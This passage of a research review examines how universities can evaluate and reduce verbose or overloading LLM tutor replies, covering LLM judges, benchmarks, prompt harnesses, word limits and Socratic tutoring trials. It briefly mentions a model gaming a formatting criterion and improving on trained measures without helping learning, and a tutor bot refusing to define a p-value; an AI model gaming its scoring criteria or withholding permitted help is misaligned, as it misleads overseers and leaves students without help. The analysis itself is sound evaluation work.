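Ratings may not reflect learning, because students rate an answer while they can still see it, and learning shows in what they can do later without it. At Berkeley, ratings were more closely related to whether students used the feedback in their next attempt than to its teaching quality as scored with a rubric. A student can fix a program by following a comment without understanding why the fix works, and Niousha and colleagues do not treat the ratings as evidence of learning.

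Surveys can also lead a university to credit the tutor with progress that came from elsewhere. Wlodarski's students reported more confidence in using AI to learn about finance (d of about 1.03) and in applying the design method (0.82). Their confidence rose most on a statement about designing a model for a real business (1.44), which did not mention AI. They had also attended lectures and worked on the project in teams, which could explain some of these gains.

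Few studies provide the data to compare ratings with learning. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* covers 88 studies, of which 10 measured what people learned and only one tested whether the learning lasted or transferred to new material. Ruffle&Riley, one of the tutors in the review, engaged students more than reading did but gave no significant short-term advantage in learning. A lecturer could check what students have learned by setting a few questions a week after they use the tutor, to be answered without it.

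### Signals in conversation logs

Logs record what all students did with the tutor, including those who never answer surveys. The clearest sign of trouble is a repeated question. Sharmin and colleagues found this or a similar sign of confusion in about 11% of the messages in StudyChat. A keyword search can find "I still don't get it", but finding a rephrased question takes a person or a language model.

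Requests to shorten or rephrase an answer are easy to interpret but rare. Even the very verbose answers in Wlodarski's sample led to only one request, so a log without any is weak evidence that answers are the right length.

Abandoned conversations are more common but harder to interpret, since the student may have left satisfied. In EduWild, 12.4% of students' conversations resumed after a gap of more than 30 minutes, so a team that counts abandoned conversations the same evening will count too many.

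When a student leaves the tutor's question unanswered, the tutor has not always failed either. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) scored 9,490 chats from nine datasets for how much the tutor scaffolded and how far the student went along with it. Students in real courses and on learning platforms often bypassed the tutor's questions to pursue their own goals, which carries no social penalty in a chat window. Neagu and colleagues argue that this often reflects a mismatch between the tutor's approach and the student's goal. For instance, a student checking a formula before an exam may not want a guided discussion.

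In programming courses, a team can also compare a student's next attempt with the feedback. Niousha and colleagues had a language model judge whether each sentence of feedback influenced the student's next edit. They compared two GPT-4 tutors, one of which also had to identify likely misconceptions from a list written by instructors. The rubric scores for guidance were almost equal (89% and 90%), but 64% to 74% of the simpler tutor's sentences influenced edits, compared with 81% to 86% of the other's. The two tutors served different cohorts a year apart, so the prompt may not explain the whole gap. A low percentage may mean that the feedback contains surplus text, although a sentence can help a student understand without leading to an edit.

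### How to build and check an LLM judge

An LLM judge can label thousands of conversations, but the quality of its labels depends on its instructions and checks. EduWild shows the usual steps. Liu and colleagues first wrote a codebook that defines each of the 29 failures they looked for and gives an example. The example for cognitive overload is a 600-word reply that uses six new terms to answer the question "what is a variable?"

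Two of the researchers then independently labelled 45 randomly chosen conversations, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. They discussed their disagreements, settled on one set of labels and refined the codebook. They used the refined codebook to write a prompt for the judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, and added 10 other labelled conversations as examples. The judge labelled the original 45, and its kappa with the agreed labels was 0.85.

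The judge may not have outperformed the two people. Some of their disagreements came from individual slips, which they corrected in discussion before the comparison with the judge. They had also refined the codebook using the same 45 conversations, so the test was easier than one on new conversations would have been. Liu and colleagues recommend a further check on a separate sample.

Kappa is necessary because raters can agree often by chance when a label is rare. If two people each marked a random 5% of conversations as failures, they would agree about 90% of the time without reading a word. Kappa corrects for this:

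κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of labels on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label.

EduWild's two figures pool all 29 codes, which makes 45 × 29 = 1,305 labels, most of them "absent". A pooled figure can hide poor agreement on one code. Suppose the researchers and the judge each mark 12 of the 45 conversations for cognitive overload, but only six of these are the same. They agree on 33 of the 45 conversations (73%), while chance alone would give 61%:

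κ = (0.733 − 0.609) / (1 − 0.609) ≈ 0.32

That is poor agreement, and the judge has missed half of the overloaded conversations. Suppose also that each conversation has about three codes, close to the average in the team's later experiment with unchanged bots, and that the judge and the researchers disagree on only 24 of the other 1,260 labels. With 36 disagreements in all, the pooled kappa is 0.85, the same as EduWild's. This example is hypothetical, but Liu and colleagues report only the pooled figure, so it is unclear how well their judge detects overload.

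The remedy is to report agreement for each label, as Sharmin and colleagues did. They checked their judge on 100 random pairs of exchanges, plus 50 chosen to include more of the rare or ambiguous labels. For each label, they reported kappa and the F1 score for cases where the label applied. The extra cases matter because 12 overloaded conversations are too few to check a judge reliably. Even if it found 10 of the 12, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 52% to 98%.

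A judge that works well elsewhere may also fail on a university's own conversations. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on three collections of answers that people had already compared. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on one collection and next to last on another. Another judge, Qwen 3 8B, almost always repeated its verdicts but was strongly biased by whether an answer came first or second. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend checking a judge for bias as well as repeatability.

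### Do LLM judges favour long answers?

A judge that favors long answers would be poor at detecting verbosity. Two 2026 tests included the same five models but reached different results. Norman and colleagues found practically no correlation (below 0.011 for all 21 judges) between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's choice.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used 50 pairs of answers in which one was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

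| Judge | Bias towards the longer answer (Soumik) | Correlation between length and choice (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 |

One possible explanation is that Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers, whose differences in quality may have mattered more than length. Soumik's pairs had nearly the same content, so a preference for length could show. Norman and colleagues also warn that their result comes from a single set of instructions and may not hold for others.

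Soumik's test is closer to a university's problem, because a verbose tutor reply is often a sound answer with unnecessary text. A judge like Llama or Gemini 2.5 Pro might overlook that text, while one like Claude Sonnet 4 might be slightly too strict. However, judges in both tests chose between two answers, and a judge that labels one conversation against a codebook may behave differently. Neither test included EduWild's judge, GPT-5.6-Sol.

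A course team can test its own judge by taking 20 or so replies that staff consider the right length, adding padding to a copy of each, and checking whether the judge flags only the padded copies. A word count is also useful because it isn't biased, but it can't separate surplus text from necessary detail. YapScore is designed to make that distinction, but it needs an agreed shortest answer, which few tutoring questions have.

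Formatting can also affect a judge's verdict. On 30 pairs with the same content, four of Soumik's five judges preferred the version with formatting such as headings or bullet points 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators preferred it 57% of the time. A judge may therefore label a long reply with tidy bullet points too leniently, so staff could also have the judge label a plain-text copy.

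### Tutoring benchmarks before release

Benchmarks let a university compare models before students use them. MRBench, which Maurya and colleagues released in 2025, rates replies to students' mistakes in mathematics on eight criteria, including whether the reply finds the mistake, offers guidance and makes the next step clear. The criterion about the next step, called actionability, comes closest to detecting answers that are too general.

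Recent models still do worst on actionability. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) used an automatic evaluator to score four commercial models on four of these criteria. The models scored 91.5% to 100% for identifying the mistake but only 46.5% to 63.5% for actionability, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest and Gemini 2.5 Flash highest.

Automatic scoring of such criteria is unreliable, though. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) reports that the best systems in a 2025 competition to predict human ratings reached average F1 scores of only about 0.58 to 0.72. It also reports that labels from an earlier LLM judge, Prometheus 2, often correlated negatively with human labels on MRBench.

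MRBench also does little to measure verbosity. According to *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026), its labels for guidance and actionability do not distinguish scaffolding from a more detailed explanation. A 600-word reply that ends with a clear next step could therefore get full marks on both.

*MathTutorBench* (2025) uses school mathematics to test whether a model can solve problems, understand a student's work and write a good tutor reply. To judge the replies, its developers trained a small scoring model on pairs of tutor messages, in which one message guided the student with hints and questions and the other was less effective. *OmniEdu* (2026) gives recent results, where a "win" means that the scoring model gave the higher score to the tested model's reply. TutorBench is a different benchmark, made by Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI.

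| Model | MathTutorBench, scaffolding wins | MathTutorBench, harder scaffolding wins | TutorBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6.3% | 2.0% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 10.5% | 17.6% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.9% | 84.3% | 54.0% |

The gap between the GPT models and Claude Opus 5 is very large on MathTutorBench but small on TutorBench, so the choice of benchmark can matter as much as the choice of model. MathTutorBench's scaffolding score is higher when a model gives hints and asks questions, so a low score does not mean that its replies are wrong or too long. A message with five questions might score well even though it would overload a student.

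TutorBench is more relevant to length and level. Scale Labs had expert tutors write a pass-or-fail checklist for each example, with items on conciseness and on whether the reply suits the student's level. Desirable features earn up to 5 points, and a critical failure, such as revealing the answer when the student wanted a hint, loses 5. The overall score combines these items, so a university would need the separate results for conciseness and level.

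High scores can also come from training aimed at the benchmarked skill. *Sherpa* (2026) describes a training method that raised a model's scaffolding score on MathTutorBench from 33.1% to 72.0%. The improvement may well be real, but *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* warns that a tutor can improve on a measure used in training without helping students learn more.

Benchmarks also reveal little about students who ignore the tutor's questions or leave. Neagu and colleagues found that students in the benchmark conversations acted on the tutor's guidance more readily than students in real use. Published scores don't cover a university's own system prompt and course files either. They can help narrow the choice of model, but the course team still has to test the finished tutor with its own questions, asking each one several times.

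### A small audit

Suppose a course team draws 45 conversations at random from the first half of term. Two people label each one separately and settle their differences, and they find cognitive overload in 12 (27%). The usual approximate 95% interval for the true rate is:

0.267 ± 1.96 × √(0.267 × 0.733 / 45) ≈ 0.267 ± 0.129

The true rate is therefore plausibly between 14% and 40%. This range shows that overload is not rare, but it is too wide to show whether a change has helped.

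Suppose the team then changes the tutor and wants to know whether the rate has halved, from 27% to 13.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting such a drop at the usual 5% significance level, each sample needs about:

n = 7.85 × (0.27 × 0.73 + 0.135 × 0.865) / 0.135² ≈ 135

The factor 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. The team would need about 135 conversations from before the change and 135 from after. With 45 in each sample, it would detect a true halving only about a third of the time.

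The formula assumes that the conversations are independent. Conversations with the same student tend to resemble one another, so the team should take only one per student or draw a larger sample. It should also compare similar weeks and assignments, since an exam week alone could change the results. For this reason, Wlodarski sampled an equal number of conversations from each class session.

An LLM judge can label far more conversations, but labelling more of them does not remove its systematic errors. Suppose it detects 80% of overloaded conversations and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If the true rate fell from 27% to 13.5%, the measured rate would fall from about 29% to 19%, a drop of a third instead of a half. The team can correct for this only if it has measured the judge's errors against human labels, ideally both before and after the change.

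### Privacy limits on reading conversations

Students may mention their health, jobs or marks in conversations with a tutor, as well as their coursework. Liu and colleagues obtained approval from their university's ethics board and replaced personal information with placeholders. Teachers and students agreed to a data-use policy and consented to research before they used the chatbots, and students had to confirm that they were at least 18.

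Liu and colleagues point out that course context can identify a student even after names are removed, for example when only one person in a seminar is writing about a particular topic. They plan to share the data only with researchers who agree not to re-identify anyone. They also say staff should not use the failure labels to grade students or rank teachers.

Stronger privacy also makes an audit less informative. Students reached EduWild's chatbots through anonymous links, so the researchers could not tell which conversations came from the same person. A course team in that position can't limit its sample to one conversation per student or see whether someone who gave up came back the next day. A random code for each student would allow both, but the people who read the conversations must not have access to the list that links codes to names.

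If a university uses an LLM judge run by an outside company, that company also receives the students' conversations. Sharmin and colleagues ran an openly available model as their judge on their own equipment, and a university could do the same. For logs that students hand in, Wlodarski recommends a one-page export, minimal retention and the right to leave out sensitive content. Students may use that right to leave out the conversations in which they were most confused, because they find them embarrassing.

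## Which instructions and interface choices keep answers short and manageable?

A course team whose tutor overwhelms students can rewrite the tutor's instructions, change how the screen presents replies, or switch to a model trained to teach more concisely. Instructions are the easiest to change, and the evidence for changing them is the strongest because the EduWild team counted failures and then ran a randomised experiment on fixing them.

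### How the EduWild harness works

Liu and colleagues' fix, which they call a harness, is a layer of instructions that software adds around a lecturer's chatbot without changing the lecturer's system prompt. It targets the six failures that occurred in more than 10% of EduWild conversations: skipped workflow steps, a missing introduction, cognitive overload, question overload, incorrect content and breaches of the lecturer's restrictions.

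Before students use the tutor, its model reads the lecturer's prompt and lists what students are supposed to do, such as drafting a thesis before getting feedback. It must support each item with an exact quote from the prompt. The software checks that each quote appears there, which makes it harder for the model to invent requirements, and then stores the list.

When a student opens the chat, the bot introduces itself in one or two sentences and asks any opening question the lecturer requires. For each later reply, the model receives the lecturer's prompt, six prompts that each target one failure, the stored list and the conversation so far. It writes the reply in a single pass, and no second model checks it.

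Under the overload prompt, the bot should start with the needed answer or a useful next step. For a broad request, such as explaining hypothesis testing, it should give a short outline and a substantial first part in about 180 to 300 words, then continue in later messages. It should leave out recaps and worked examples the student didn't ask for, but not cut its reasoning short. The word range is a guide, and a lower figure in the lecturer's prompt takes precedence.

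The question prompt lets the bot make only one request of the student per reply, for either one piece of information or one small action. The bot may not combine several requests into one question. If the student skips an important question, the bot should simplify it instead of adding more. Under these rules, the tutor that answered "What is a p-value?" with five questions would have to define the term and ask at most one question.

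### What the harness changed

To test the harness, Liu and colleagues recruited 200 paid US college students through the website Prolific to play the intended users of EduWild's ten busiest bots. They randomly assigned each student to one bot, either in its original form or with the harness. Four of the bots answered questions about a syllabus or course logistics, three supported writing or analysis, and three taught a subject. Students first read a description of the user they would play and passed a short comprehension check. The task took a median of eight minutes.

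The table gives the share of conversations in which the judge from the original count found each failure, with every bot counted equally.

| Failure | Original bots | With the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive overload | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Question overload | 27.7% | 1.1% |
| Skipped workflow step | 43.9% | 32.2% |
| Breach of the lecturer's restrictions | 12.1% | 5.0% |
| Incorrect content | 10.3% | 2.1% |
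| Missing introduction | 6.9% | 0.9% |
| Over-scaffolding | 17.5% | 0.8% |
| Repeating the same question or explanation | 17.8% | 2.8% |
| Early full answer | 6.0% | 9.8% |

With the harness, cognitive overload fell by about 32 percentage points (95% interval 24 to 40) and question overload by about 27 points (19 to 34). Over-scaffolding and repetition also fell, although the harness did not target them. It was much less successful at making bots follow the lecturer's workflow, and 55.7% of conversations still had at least one failure, compared with 84.7% without it.

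The bots gave full answers early more often. Liu and colleagues suggest that instructions against excessive questions and hints push a bot to give answers sooner, and the overload prompt does ask for the needed answer first. With only 100 conversations in each group, a rough calculation puts the true change anywhere from a 4-point fall to an 11-point rise. The increase could be chance, but a lecturer who copies these prompts should check for early full answers.

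Because participants were randomly assigned, the harness very likely caused the large drops, but it is less clear whether they would be as large in a real course. Participants had no coursework of their own at stake, so they had little reason to mind getting an explanation in instalments, and eight minutes is too short to show whether students would tire of this over a term. The researchers also wrote the six prompts to prevent the same failures the judge looks for, so the bots may have improved most on what this judge detects. It is unclear how well the judge detects overload in particular.

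Liu and colleagues did not measure learning. They also did not test the parts of the harness separately, so a lecturer who copies only the overload prompt might get most of the benefit or very little.

### Fixed word limits

A word limit is easy to write into a prompt. *A Faculty-Constructed AI Tutor for Personalized Learning and Remediation* (Malhotra, 2026) describes one used in an immunology course for third-year pharmacy students at California Northstate University. After a 20-question quiz, students pasted the questions they had missed into ChatGPT with a standard prompt. It asked for an explanation of each in at most 150 words, three new practice questions with answers for each, and a ten-minute review plan.

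Students averaged 69.1% on the quiz and 79.8% on the midterm exam about a week later. The study had no comparison group, the two tests had different questions, and students had other ways to prepare for the exam. The scores are therefore weak evidence of the tutor's effect and can't show whether the 150-word limit helped.

The limit also applied to each concept, not to the whole reply. The average student missed about six questions, so ChatGPT could stay within the limit and still write 900 words of explanation, 18 practice questions with answers and a study plan. A limit per concept keeps each explanation short, but a student who missed many questions still gets a long reply. The harness's overload prompt would spread the same material over several messages.

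In *Say Less, Mean Better*, Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) tested a limit on the whole reply. They gave 330 general questions to three small, openly available models, with and without an instruction to answer completely in about 200 words. The instruction cut the total text by 45.3%. An LLM judge rated 22.0% of the shorter answers incomplete, compared with 14.7% of those written without the instruction, and the average quality score fell slightly, from 8.42 to 8.07 out of 10. The judge tended to report missing parts that a human reader did not, so both rates are probably too high.

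The same instruction shortened one model's answers by 17.5% and another's by 68.4%. An instruction that works with one model may therefore need rewording when the university changes models.

Cutting answers off worked much worse. When Alyosify and colleagues cut the original answers to about the length their own method produced, the quality score dropped to 6.46. Their method scored 8.04. It combines the 200-word instruction with software that lets the model stop early only at the end of a sentence or another natural break. A university should therefore not rely on the maximum output length setting, which can stop a reply in mid-sentence.

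A target length can also make short answers longer. With the full method, one model's answers to mathematics questions grew by 42%, from 183 to 260 tokens. This may be why the harness applies its range only to broad requests, since a student who asks for a deadline does not need 180 words.

### Why a cap can remove needed reasoning

An explanation needs more words when it has more connected steps and when the student already knows fewer of them. A fixed word limit doesn't adjust for either. For example, a proof by induction has to show that a statement holds for the first case and that each case implies the next. A tutor limited to 100 words may shorten the second part to "the rest follows by algebra", which may be where the student is stuck.

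Length caps can also affect accuracy, because a model continues from its own text and writing out the work can help it reach a correct result. Many current models do this work in separate reasoning text before they reply, which makes capping the visible reply less risky for accuracy, but the student still needs to see the steps.

Shorter answers lose content as well as padding. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) tested several output restrictions on three openly available models, using GPT-4o to list the factual claims in each unrestricted answer and check which survived. On average, the answers lost claims at almost the same rate as length. Banning bullet points left answers with 89% of their length but only 58% of their claims, so a formatting rule can change what an answer covers even if it barely changes the word count.

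Removing claims can improve a tutor's reply. The student had not asked for most of the claims in the 600-word reply about p-values and could not yet use them. A word limit alone doesn't determine what is cut, so the instruction has to specify what to leave out, as the harness does with recaps and unrequested examples.

### Does asking for brevity make answers less accurate?

The best-known evidence that it can comes from *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark by the AI testing company Giskard that tested 17 models with questions based on false or satirical stories. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. No such plan existed, but in the paper's example the model named Italy and described a secret agreement.

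The researchers compared neutral system prompts with ones such as "Answer the question briefly". The brief versions made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%. *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), Giskard's own account of the results, offers a likely reason. Correcting a false assumption takes more words than accepting it, because the answer has to point out the assumption, explain the error and give the right information.

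Students often ask questions that contain a mistake. The statistics student who misread p = 0.03 might ask, "How do I write up a 97% chance that the method works?" A tutor told to be brief could supply a sentence for the report and leave the misunderstanding uncorrected. The models tested in Phare date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may handle such questions better, but the risk is easy to test for.

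In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) found that limiting answers to 50 words on mathematics problems, or 10 words on reading comprehension, raised the accuracy of large models by 26 percentage points. Hakim argues that elaborating causes these models to make errors.

But the gain applies only to 115 of the 1,485 problems, which Hakim picked because large models did worse on them than small ones. Scores on such problems are likely to rise after almost any change to the prompt. On reading comprehension, where a model has to connect several sentences, the limit did not close the gap between large and small models. Accuracy fell for both when Hakim asked for only the final answer, so some written reasoning seems to have helped.

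Shorter answers can be more accurate if the model drops the claims it is least sure of. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes training that rewarded a model for answers supported by retrieved documents, which made its biographies shorter as a by-product. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the correct share rose from 29% to 63%.

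Under the EduWild harness, incorrect content fell from 10.3% to 2.1% of conversations, which fits with these findings. Besides asking for brevity, the harness required the bot, in one of its six prompts, to base claims on available evidence and to admit uncertainty. In the set-up Liu and colleagues describe, bots saw the names of the lecturers' attached files but not the contents, so the four bots that answered syllabus questions were at obvious risk of inventing a due date or an attendance rule. The prompt about evidence and uncertainty may account for much of the improvement.

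Length could explain some of the rest, because a shorter conversation has fewer chances to contain an error. If each statement has a 1% chance of being wrong, a conversation with 40 statements has a 33% chance of at least one error, and one with 20 statements has an 18% chance. A student sees fewer errors in the shorter conversation, but each statement is just as likely to be wrong.

The same effect can distort checks on grounding. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports a test on 50 questions in which one-sentence answers scored 0.18 higher on average than detailed ones for faithfulness to the retrieved passages. After the researchers adjusted for length, the detailed answers scored 0.11 higher. A team that shortens replies and sees its grounding score rise should therefore also compare errors per statement.

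Course teams can still ask for shorter replies, but "be brief" is a poor way to do it. A safer instruction lets the tutor use extra words to correct a mistake in the question. A course team could also ask the tutor about 20 questions that contain common student misconceptions, before and after adding any length rule, and count how many it corrects each time.

### Letting students choose the level of detail

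A single length will not suit a whole class, so another option is to let students set the level. This also gives the tutor information that a nine-word message usually lacks. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) had 16 people, mostly academics with science backgrounds, explore topics they knew little about, spending 15 minutes with an ordinary chatbot and 15 minutes with one that had a five-point complexity slider.

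Thirteen of the 16 valued the slider's flexibility, but ten wanted its levels to be more distinct. Thirteen also found the ordinary chatbot inconsistent, sometimes giving too much information or jargon and sometimes too little.

Panigrahi and August then tested whether models can produce five distinct levels. They asked for versions of 98 answers aimed at readers from college students to senior researchers. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, increased the share of unfamiliar words at every step for only 46% of the questions, and the amount of information for 33%. Both are far better than chance, which would put five versions in the right order less than 1% of the time. But the models increased length much more consistently, so a student who moves the slider up may get a longer answer that is no more advanced. A course tutor might do better with two or three clearly different settings, each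 with a sample answer from the lecturer.

The study measured people's preferences but did not test their learning. A student who always picks the easiest level might avoid the terms the exam will use.

Expandable sections are a less demanding alternative because students see the short answer before deciding whether they want more. *Precision Proactivity* (2025), a study of AI-assisted work rather than learning, recommends this approach, which it calls structured disclosure. Assumptions, worked examples and unusual cases stay hidden until the user opens them. The reply about p-values could show the definition and the coin example, with "two kinds of error" and "one-sided tests" as headings the student can open.

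According to *Precision Proactivity*, the sections should deepen the current task and not introduce new tasks by default. This would rule out most of the 600-word reply's extra topics, even as optional headings. A long row of headings might also suggest to an anxious student that everything is required.

### One step at a time

An interface can also make the tutor stop after each step. In *Agentic Education*, Naboulsi (2026) describes building such a course, in which Claude Code, an AI programming tool, teaches people how to use it. Naboulsi points out that an AI instructor, unlike a human one, can produce unlimited teaching in one response, so the course materials contain explicit pauses where the instructor must wait for the learner.

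In Naboulsi's pilot, 27 participants reported more confidence in all ten skills the course covers. The course's pauses may have contributed little to this, because the course also adjusted the instructor's tone and amount of help, and the pilot did not test the pauses separately. An AI physics tutor at Harvard also gave brief replies one step at a time.

Fixed steps can frustrate students who need a different route. STEPS, a tutor for introductory chemistry described in *Development and Implementation of an AI Tutor To Scaffold Problem-Solving*, took students through a set sequence of questions. One student complained, "It wouldn't let me use my own solution path". Others found the explanations unclear or not detailed enough, or kept getting prompts to think when they did not know the answer. Short steps can prevent overload but still leave students stuck, so students need a way to skip a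 step or ask for a full explanation.

A tutor also has to choose which step comes next. In *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026) gave that choice to a small program separate from the language model. The language model first maps the subtopics a question depends on, which for a question about tariffs and sanctions might include international relations and diplomacy. The program then picks the subtopic to teach next and decides when to move on, while the language model conducts the conversation. In tests, more simulated students reached full mastery with this tutor, and in fewer turns, than with leading general models or a model specialised in teaching through questions.

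The simulation favoured this design because, in the student model that Tio and colleagues used for training, a student cannot make any progress on a subtopic before mastering everything it depends on. Real students can often follow a topic despite a gap or two in the prerequisites, and some would rather get a direct answer to the question they asked.

### Training models to teach concisely

A university can also use a model trained to avoid long answers. Developers can train one by penalising length, though in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues a penalty made a small model more confident and less accurate. Newer results suggest that the penalty's strength and form matter a great deal.

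In *Parameter-Efficient Conciseness Adaptation*, Abbas, Malik and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions and added a term that made it more likely to stop once it passed a set length. They tried three strengths of this term.

| Strength of the length term | Average answer (tokens) | Correct multiple-choice answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 40.8% |
| 0.25 | 70 | 44.0% |
| 0.50 | 66 | 31.9% |
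| 1.00 | 65 | 4.6% |

The light setting cut answer length by 73%, and accuracy rose by 3 points, a gain small enough to be chance. At the heaviest setting, most answers to the test questions were one or two tokens long, and accuracy fell sharply. Average length on ordinary questions barely differed between the three settings, so word counts alone would not have shown the drop in accuracy.

Length limits that adapt to the problem seem to preserve accuracy better than fixed ones. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that tight fixed limits shortened a reasoning model's output from about 8,300 to 5,400 tokens but reduced its score on one hard mathematics competition from 68.5% to 55.5%. An adaptive method shortened output by 29% and lowered average accuracy by only 1.2 points.

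Developers can instead avoid the problem of training on one reply at a time by rewarding good teaching over a whole conversation. In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to tutor simulated students on school mathematics. A judge scored each finished conversation on eight criteria, including whether the tutor managed cognitive load and avoided giving away the answer. A separate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the trained model with other models on a 100-point scale.

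| Model | Managing cognitive load | Not giving away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 72.3 | 41.1 |
| The same model after PEARL training | 86.9 | 76.5 |
| GPT-5.1 with a tutoring prompt | 94.2 | 51.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with a tutoring prompt | 98.2 | 80.4 |

The training helped, but two general models with a prompt managed load even better. For most universities, a good prompt on a strong model is therefore the easier choice, though this kind of training may suit those that must run a smaller model on their own computers. GPT-5.1 scored high on managing load but low on withholding answers, a trade-off similar to the one in the EduWild experiment. A team that measures only overload could easily miss this trade-off.

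*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* cites a 2024 study in which training on tutoring dialogues made models worse at factual accuracy and reasoning. A model may also exploit the criteria it is scored on. One criterion in Google's rubric, described in *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), is whether the tutor uses bullet points and other formatting to break information into manageable chunks. A model could meet it by formatting the same 600 words more neatly.

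Simulated students are a particular problem when the aim is to avoid overload. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trained tutors by rewarding them for what a simulated student could do alone afterwards, but it acknowledges that language models lack human working memory. A simulated student can read a 600-word reply with six new terms and use all of it in the next message, so a tutor trained this way may never learn that such a reply is too much for a human student.

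## When should a tutor give the answer, and when should it hold back?

A tutor can avoid a long explanation by offering a hint or a question instead, or by giving the solution without guidance. Both replies may be short enough to meet any word limit, but either can be wrong for the student.

Instructions against one of these failures can encourage the other. With the EduWild harness, over-scaffolding almost disappeared, but early full answers became somewhat more common. Conversely, a rule against giving answers can make a tutor hold back too much, as with the bot that refused to define a p-value.

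### Different chatbots err in different directions

Of the 900 conversations in EduWild, 8.6% contained an early full answer and 5.7% over-scaffolding. For Liu and colleagues, over-scaffolding includes asking guiding questions about a plain fact, such as giving five hints in a row about a definition the student only needed to look up.

Most cases came from a few bots. The physics tutor that gave early answers in over half of its conversations accounts for roughly 61 of the 77 early-answer cases. The other bots' combined rate was about 2%. Two different bots over-scaffolded most often, in 28% of 93 conversations and 43% of 35, and together they account for about 41 of the 51 over-scaffolding cases.

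Telling all 35 bots to "give fewer answers" would have been right for the physics tutor but would probably have made the other two worse. A course team therefore needs to find out whether its own tutor gives answers too readily or holds back too much before it changes the prompt.

The logs also contain clues to the causes. In 57.1% of the conversations where the bot gave an early answer, it had not asked what the student knew or had tried. In about two-thirds of the conversations where it over-scaffolded, it also repeated the same question or explanation without progress. A bot that answers too early needs an instruction to ask for an attempt first, while one that over-scaffolds needs an instruction on when to stop asking.

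### Asking questions after each mistake

The best evidence for holding back comes from the online experiment in *Turning Errors into Successes*, published by Carnegie Mellon researchers in November 2026. They recruited 400 US adults, with an average age of about 40, who could not write an equation for the dimensions in a problem like this one: a farmer has 200 feet of fencing for a rectangular enclosure that needs no fence on the side along a river. One correct answer is 2x + y = 200.

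Participants then practised on three new fence problems, which involved a gate, internal dividers and materials with different prices. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of feedback, given after each attempt. One group saw only the correct equation. A second also got a pre-written explanation and a diagram. A third got the same material as the second, and after a mistake Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote them two or three sentences about their own error. The fourth chatted with a Socratic tutor, which teaches by asking questions. This tutor ran on the same model and kept its guiding replies to two to four sentences.

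In one conversation, a participant had to fence a dog daycare with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate, and wrote x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and then how the gate would change it. The participant removed a whole side, so the tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side. The participant then wrote the correct equation, 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. The tutor was set to state the equation and explain it if six replies did not lead to a correct answer.

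| Feedback | Practice time (minutes) | Score on harder versions of the practised problems | Score on a problem combining several skills | Frustration (1–6) | Helpfulness of feedback (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 6.8 | 41% | 46% | 3.13 | 4.18 |
| Pre-written explanation | 6.8 | 48% | 41% | 3.23 | 4.43 |
| Personalised explanation | 7.3 | 42% | 36% | 3.05 | 4.77 |
| Socratic tutor | 13.3 | 54% | 42% | 2.53 | 5.03 |

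Participants corrected 131 of their 206 errors (64%) with the tutor's help. On the harder versions of the practised problems, they scored 9 percentage points above the average of the two explanation groups (0.24 standard deviations, p = 0.048). They had no advantage on the problem that combined several skills or on another river-type problem.

The researchers had predicted that the Socratic tutor would bring no learning benefit and that the extra time would make practice feel more burdensome. Participants did take nearly twice as long, but they reported less frustration, less burden and more interest than the explanation groups, with each difference just under 0.4 standard deviations.

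Explaining the answer did not reliably teach more than just showing it, as had also been predicted, although participants rated explanations as more helpful. The mismatch is clearest for personalised explanations. Participants rated these well above the bare answer, but the groups that received each scored almost the same. The researchers note that the personalised text was added to the general explanation and may have been redundant.

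The Socratic tutor's learning advantage is less certain than the gain in motivation. Its p-value is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and with groups of about 100, the 6-point gap between the tutor and the pre-written explanation alone could be due to chance. The other groups could also have used the extra six minutes to solve more problems. All the tests came straight after practice, and the participants were paid adults, not students with coursework to finish.

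The tutor also had an easier job than most, because every problem had one correct equation, which the tutor received in advance, and ordinary software checked each participant's answer. The models in Yasir and colleagues' logic study had to judge the steps themselves and often misjudged them. A tutor that asks guiding questions about an error the student did not make could do more harm than one that shows the solution.

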